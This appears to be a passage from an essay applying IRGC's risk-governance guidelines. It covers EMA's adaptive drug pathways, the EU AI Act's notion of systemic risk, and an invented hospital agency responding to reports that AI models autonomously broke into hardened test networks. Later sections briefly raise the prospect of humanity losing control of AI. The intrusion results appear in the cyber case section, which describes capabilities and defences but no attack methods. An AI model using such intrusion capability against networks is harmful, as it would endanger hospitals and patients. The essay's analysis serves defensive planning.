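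According to *Adaptive pathways*, EMA's announcement of the pilot's results, companies submitted 62 applications. EMA selected 18 for detailed meetings, and seven had gone on to formal advice by the end of the pilot. It judged most of the proposals unsuitable and advised those companies to follow the traditional route. EMA concluded that the approach could bring together regulators, patients and the bodies that assess a drug's value to agree on a plan for collecting evidence. It also stressed that the approach was not a new route to approval, since it used existing legal tools.

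The pilot ended before any of its drugs had received approval, as Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) point out in *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*. Nobody had therefore monitored a drug that came through the pilot or revised its approved use in light of new evidence, so the pilot did not test whether the approach works for patients. Yet in 2018 IRGC listed adaptive licensing among the areas where regulators already applied planned adaptive governance.

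Davis and colleagues also doubt that the later stages would work as planned. Nearly half of the drugs that pass mid-stage trials fail in the larger trials that follow, mostly because they are unsafe or ineffective. Early approval can therefore expose patients to a drug that a later trial would have stopped. Companies took a median of four years to complete the confirming studies for drugs with conditional approval in the EU, and half of the studies finished after substantial delays. By then doctors may be used to prescribing the drug, and evidence of harm may arrive piecemeal and be open to dispute.

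Their most worrying example is bedaquiline, a drug for treatment-resistant tuberculosis. The EMA approved it in 2014 based on an indirect measure of benefit, although trial data indicated a fivefold increase in the risk of death. The agency did not require results from a study of long-term mortality until 2022. A review that depends on such a study can do little for patients who take the drug in the meantime.

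According to Davis and colleagues, EMA argues in its defence that companies generally comply well with demands for further studies and that monitoring improved after EU law changed in 2012. The critics accept that the agency's safety committee became more active, but note that the evidence concerned its procedures and not patients' safety. Their own evidence comes from earlier fast approvals, so it does not prove that adaptive pathways would fail, but it is still relevant because EMA planned to use the same legal tool.

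Other critics objected to how little EMA had disclosed. In a statement published by Medical Xpress (2016), Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments complained that EMA, citing confidentiality and trade secrets, had given no details of the seven cases. Secrecy is a particular problem in a pilot because the purpose of a pilot is to let people learn from the results.

An organisation that plans to revise a rule should therefore decide when it will review the rule, what evidence it needs by then, who will pay for and publish that evidence, and who can withdraw permission if the evidence is not available. Withdrawing a permission is usually harder than widening one, because by the time of the review some people depend on it.

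### Who runs the process and how to judge it

In the 2015 guidelines, the conductor brings experts and decision-makers together, checks their methods, organises reviews and reports on the results. Senior managers, not the conductor, choose the response, and a separate "risk owner", where the organisation has one, is accountable for managing the risk. IRGC warns the conductor against becoming a "prophet of doom" and suggests announcing good news too, such as the removal of a threat from the watch list.

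In 2018 IRGC split the coordinating role in two. A process manager applies the agreed steps, while a navigator helps the organisation develop new abilities during a transition. In a small organisation, one person can do both jobs. Neither role carries the authority to balance short-term goals against long-term ones, so even a skilled coordinator cannot make up for a board that will not act. IRGC notes that leaders may underinvest because they expect to leave before the trouble comes.

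An organisation can judge whether the work is worthwhile by its outcomes or its procedures. Outcomes are more convincing evidence, but avoided losses are hard to estimate, as Swiss Re found. IRGC therefore relies largely on procedures: whether the methods are scientifically sound, the data current and the discussions open. This is reasonable, but a well-run process can still miss an important risk. The conductor also has to demonstrate the value of a process he or she coordinates, which is a good reason to follow IRGC's advice and bring in outside reviewers.

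An organisation can measure some outcomes without estimating avoided losses. It can keep dated lists of the threats it accepted and rejected, then check every few years which ones materialised and which events were on neither list. It can also record how long it took to reach a decision after each warning. These records would not prove that the process had prevented harm, but they would show whether the organisation was noticing risks early and acting on them.

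IRGC reports no such test of its own guidelines, and no comparison of losses between organisations that followed the steps and those that did not. Its examples also don't show that organisations adopted the guidelines, because Swiss Re and EFSA had built their systems before the 2015 text appeared, and IRGC learned from them.

*Risk management* (2023), a later technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the same subject and is also known as ISO/TS 31050. It applies ISO's general risk-management process to emerging risks, proposes indicators of resilience and has an annex on systemic risks. It clearly overlaps with IRGC's work, but its foreword credits two ISO technical committees and does not mention IRGC. Both organisations could have drawn on earlier work, such as a 2013 European agreement on emerging risks from technology that IRGC reviewed.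 Singapore adopted the ISO text unchanged in 2025, according to the Singapore Standards eShop's entry for *Risk management* (2025).

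## Applying the guidelines to advanced AI

Both guidelines discuss AI mainly as a tool. In 2015 IRGC observed that AI was making it cheaper to search scientific papers and public opinion for early signs of change. In 2018 it added that AI could help analysts understand the connections within a system. IRGC discusses AI as a danger in the 2018 text only in some lines on automated driving and in a passage on foresight. That passage cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of powerful technologies, for exploring "futuristic systemic risks" from AI and ways to reduce the harm in advance.

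### IRGC's later work on AI

In July 2018 IRGC brought together about thirty scientists, developers, policy experts and insurers to discuss algorithms that learn from data and make decisions in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and driving. IRGC's *The governance of decision-making algorithms* (2018) presents conclusions about bias, accuracy compared with human decisions, liability, and whether people can still take back control. It also calls for assessing each field of use separately.

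IRGC applied adaptive regulation to AI in the case of self-driving cars. Morgan and colleagues recount that participants at a 2016 conference in London considered how safe the cars should be before regulators allow them on the road. Waiting for perfect cars would leave people exposed to the errors of human drivers. Regulators might therefore allow the cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers, or arguably even slightly less safe, because early experience would help developers improve them faster. This argument depends on accidents staying small. One car's mistake may kill several people, but engineers can study it and correct the software. If a flaw let an attacker take over a whole fleet, engineers would have much less opportunity to learn from mistakes.

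Florin (2022), in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, comes closer to the 2015 guidelines. She notes that digital technologies can spread faster than researchers can gather evidence about them, and suggests a precautionary approach to some uses of AI. Developers would have to guard against harm until there was enough evidence that the technology would not cause severe harm, or that techniques existed to prevent it. She also wants governments to rule out some uses whatever their benefits, possibly including weapons that use an algorithm to decide whom to kill. But she thinks policymakers should concentrate on particular uses of AI, because the benefits and risks arise from those uses.

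Florin's advice suits a system with one purpose, such as scoring loan applications. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can find software flaws for an owner who wants to repair them or a thief who wants to exploit them. The thief already has the model by the time a regulator learns of the harmful use. Florin was writing nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when this problem was less pressing.

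### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which has separate rules for general-purpose models, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from IRGC. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", for example through companies that build products on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

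IRGC treats systemic risk as a property of a connected system, whatever sets off the failure. Suppose every large bank used the same simple credit-scoring program, and an error in it made them all stop lending on the same day. IRGC's definition would cover this risk, but the Act's would not, because the program is not a general-purpose model. Conversely, the Act's preamble includes the risk of models making biological weapons easier to develop, even though an attack with such a weapon need not spread from one failing part of a system to another. The two meanings overlap where the preamble mentions a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

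The Act's definition is easier to enforce because a regulator can estimate the computation and test the model, but it directs attention to the developer. An organisation with old, closely connected computers also needs IRGC's definition, because its own network may determine how far an attack spreads.

### A case: AI models that break into networks

IRGC lists cyber-security as a systemic risk. Its guidelines on emerging risks also apply, because computer break-ins are a familiar crime that now occurs under new conditions created by AI. As an illustration, this section applies IRGC's steps to an invented national agency that runs the computer systems of public hospitals. The agency's decisions are also invented, but the test results, laws and company measures are real.

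The signal comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run.

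Some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so a thousand attempts would cost roughly $170,000. Real networks have defenders and could cost more to attack, but an attacker with a cheap method has little need to choose between hospitals. Many hospitals could fail in the same week and be unable to take each other's patients.

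In April the agency might reasonably have rated the threat unlikely, since the test network was so weak. Filtering by exposure and lead time would have kept it on the list. The hospitals are highly exposed because they share software and some of their equipment is too old to update. Lead time depends on when outsiders could use a comparable model without safeguards, for instance because a developer has published one for download. Suppose the agency's experts estimate that this would happen six to twelve months after the December result.

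The agency could update software and separate the hospitals' networks in time, since this would take four months. Replacing the old equipment would take thirty months, which is a year and a half too long even on the most hopeful estimate. The agency should therefore order the replacements now and plan to disconnect whatever it cannot replace in time.

The agency can then look for measures that match IRGC's options. Incident reporting, for example, acts on information asymmetry, a contributing factor, because developers know far more about their models than a hospital agency does. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required incident reports within 15 days since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first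 violation. These are state laws, so an agency elsewhere would need an arrangement to see the reports. It would also need warnings from tests, since incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

Sharing information can create a risk. Morgan and colleagues explain that IRGC, in its work on synthetic biology, considered how safety officials can learn what is dangerous without giving the same knowledge to people who would misuse it. The hospital agency needs to know which kinds of networks a model can enter and how quickly. A public report can give that information without describing how the model does it.

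Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This precaution resembles the limited, reversible exposure that IRGC recommends, because a company can widen access later but cannot undo what users have already done with a model. The pause only partly protects the hospitals, because it does not bind OpenAI, which made both models in the December test. The agency also has no influence over when the pause ends.

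The agency has more control over reducing vulnerability. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. A proof can cover every input within its stated limits, while ordinary testing tries only a sample. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

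Each proof has limits. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not cover larger inputs. No proof about a library can stop an attacker who has stolen a password. The agency would have to check which of the 123 libraries its hospitals use and whether the proofs cover how the hospitals use them.

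IRGC wants an organisation to decide on reviews before it acts. The agency could agree on these triggers:

| Event | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A model beats a hardened test network with active defenders and no extra access | Managers review the plan within two weeks |
| A developer publishes a downloadable model that matches the December result | The agency disconnects equipment it cannot update |
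| A hospital suffers an intrusion by an AI model | The agency starts at Step 5, IRGC's entry point for emergencies |
| Six months pass without any of these events | Managers hold a scheduled review and may relax some measures |

The first trigger specifies the test conditions because managers could otherwise argue for weeks about whether a result like December's counted, given the setup error.

### Risks to other people

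The hospital agency is protecting its own systems and patients, but an AI developer may impose most of a risk on people outside the company. IRGC's process can miss this because the 2015 guidelines filter threats mainly by how they would affect the organisation itself. A developer could apply this filter carefully and still drop the threat to hospitals because its own networks were secure. IRGC does ask whether a response distributes benefits and risks fairly, but only at Step 3, which a threat rejected at Step 1 never reaches.

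IRGC's guidelines are also for public bodies, which can select threats using broader criteria. IRGC describes the Dutch National Risk Assessment, in which experts rate threats by deaths, serious injuries, economic cost, ecological damage, disruption of everyday life and harm to democracy, among other criteria. The government then considers which threats it has the capabilities to address. An AI model that endangered hospitals would rank high in this assessment even if its developer would lose nothing.

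IRGC also recommends that organisations develop strategies jointly. A developer could, for instance, let hospital agencies use a new model to find weaknesses before its general release. IRGC uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the danger of working separately. Before the attacks, several US intelligence agencies held pieces of information that, if combined, might have prevented some of the hijackings.

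But cooperation does not remove a developer's incentive to release first and leave caution to its competitors. Public bodies need legal powers to remove that incentive, and IRGC's guidelines cannot grant them. The AI Act gives the European Commission some, including the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. The objection therefore holds when a developer uses the guidelines alone, but it is much weaker when a regulator sets the criteria and can enforce the result.

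### Reviews that come too late

The report on the institute's hardest network came about eight months after the first success on its small one. An agency that reviewed its plans every January would have missed both, because no model had beaten even the small network in January 2026, and two would have beaten the hardest by the next review.

Preset triggers are a good reply, and IRGC supports them: when an approaching regime shift becomes visible, it "must trigger a rapid revision" of the strategy. But a trigger helps only if there is enough time left to respond:

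time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose testers need one month to evaluate a new model, managers need half a month to decide, and the technical work takes four months, for a total of 5.5 months. If attackers can use a comparable model after six months, the agency finishes two weeks early, but a second month of testing would make it two weeks late. The agency can gain time by preparing the technical work in advance, or by choosing an earlier trigger and accepting more false alarms.

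Starting at Step 5 saves time, but the agency then skips the exploration and scenarios it would have used to decide which systems to disconnect first. Starting there works best for an organisation that completed those steps before the emergency.

Reviewing more often also has drawbacks, so Morgan and colleagues conclude that the best interval varies from case to case. For AI, the agency could keep its purchasing rules fixed for a year but revise its emergency measures at any time in response to test results. The objection therefore counts against reviewing only on a fixed schedule, which IRGC does not require.

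### Harm that allows no recovery

Resilience depends on a system being able to recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it cannot bring back patients who died while the records were unavailable. Some AI researchers fear irreversible harm on a much larger scale, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI systems. IRGC did not design its typology of emerging risks to anticipate such cases. The argument for allowing imperfect self-driving cars on the road early would not hold in these cases either, because it depends on learning from mistakes.

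The precautionary option answers this objection in principle, since IRGC intends it for irreversible harm. But people disagree about which AI activities could cause such harm, and precaution can also delay useful work. For example, the same general progress in AI that makes models better at attacking software also enables them to write security proofs.

The same disagreement appears in the debate over whether to slow AI development or prepare society for its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume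 this will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, institutions will often have time to adapt.

Amodei argues for pacing development itself. In the same announcement, he said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a precaution in IRGC's sense.

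*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. That would barely help a hospital agency that needs four months to separate its networks. The estimate is a strong reason not to rely on one company's short delay, but it does not show that a longer delay by all the leading developers would achieve as little. The six weeks may also improve Anthropic's own security more than they slow AI progress in general.

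Kapoor and his co-authors have the better case on network intrusion, where defenders know many of the measures they need and can carry them out whatever developers decide. But their argument from slow organisational change is weaker here, because an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI. If a harm would be irreversible, backups and separate networks could at most make it less likely, so developers would have to hold back before the dangerous capability existed, and for long enough that the delay mattered.
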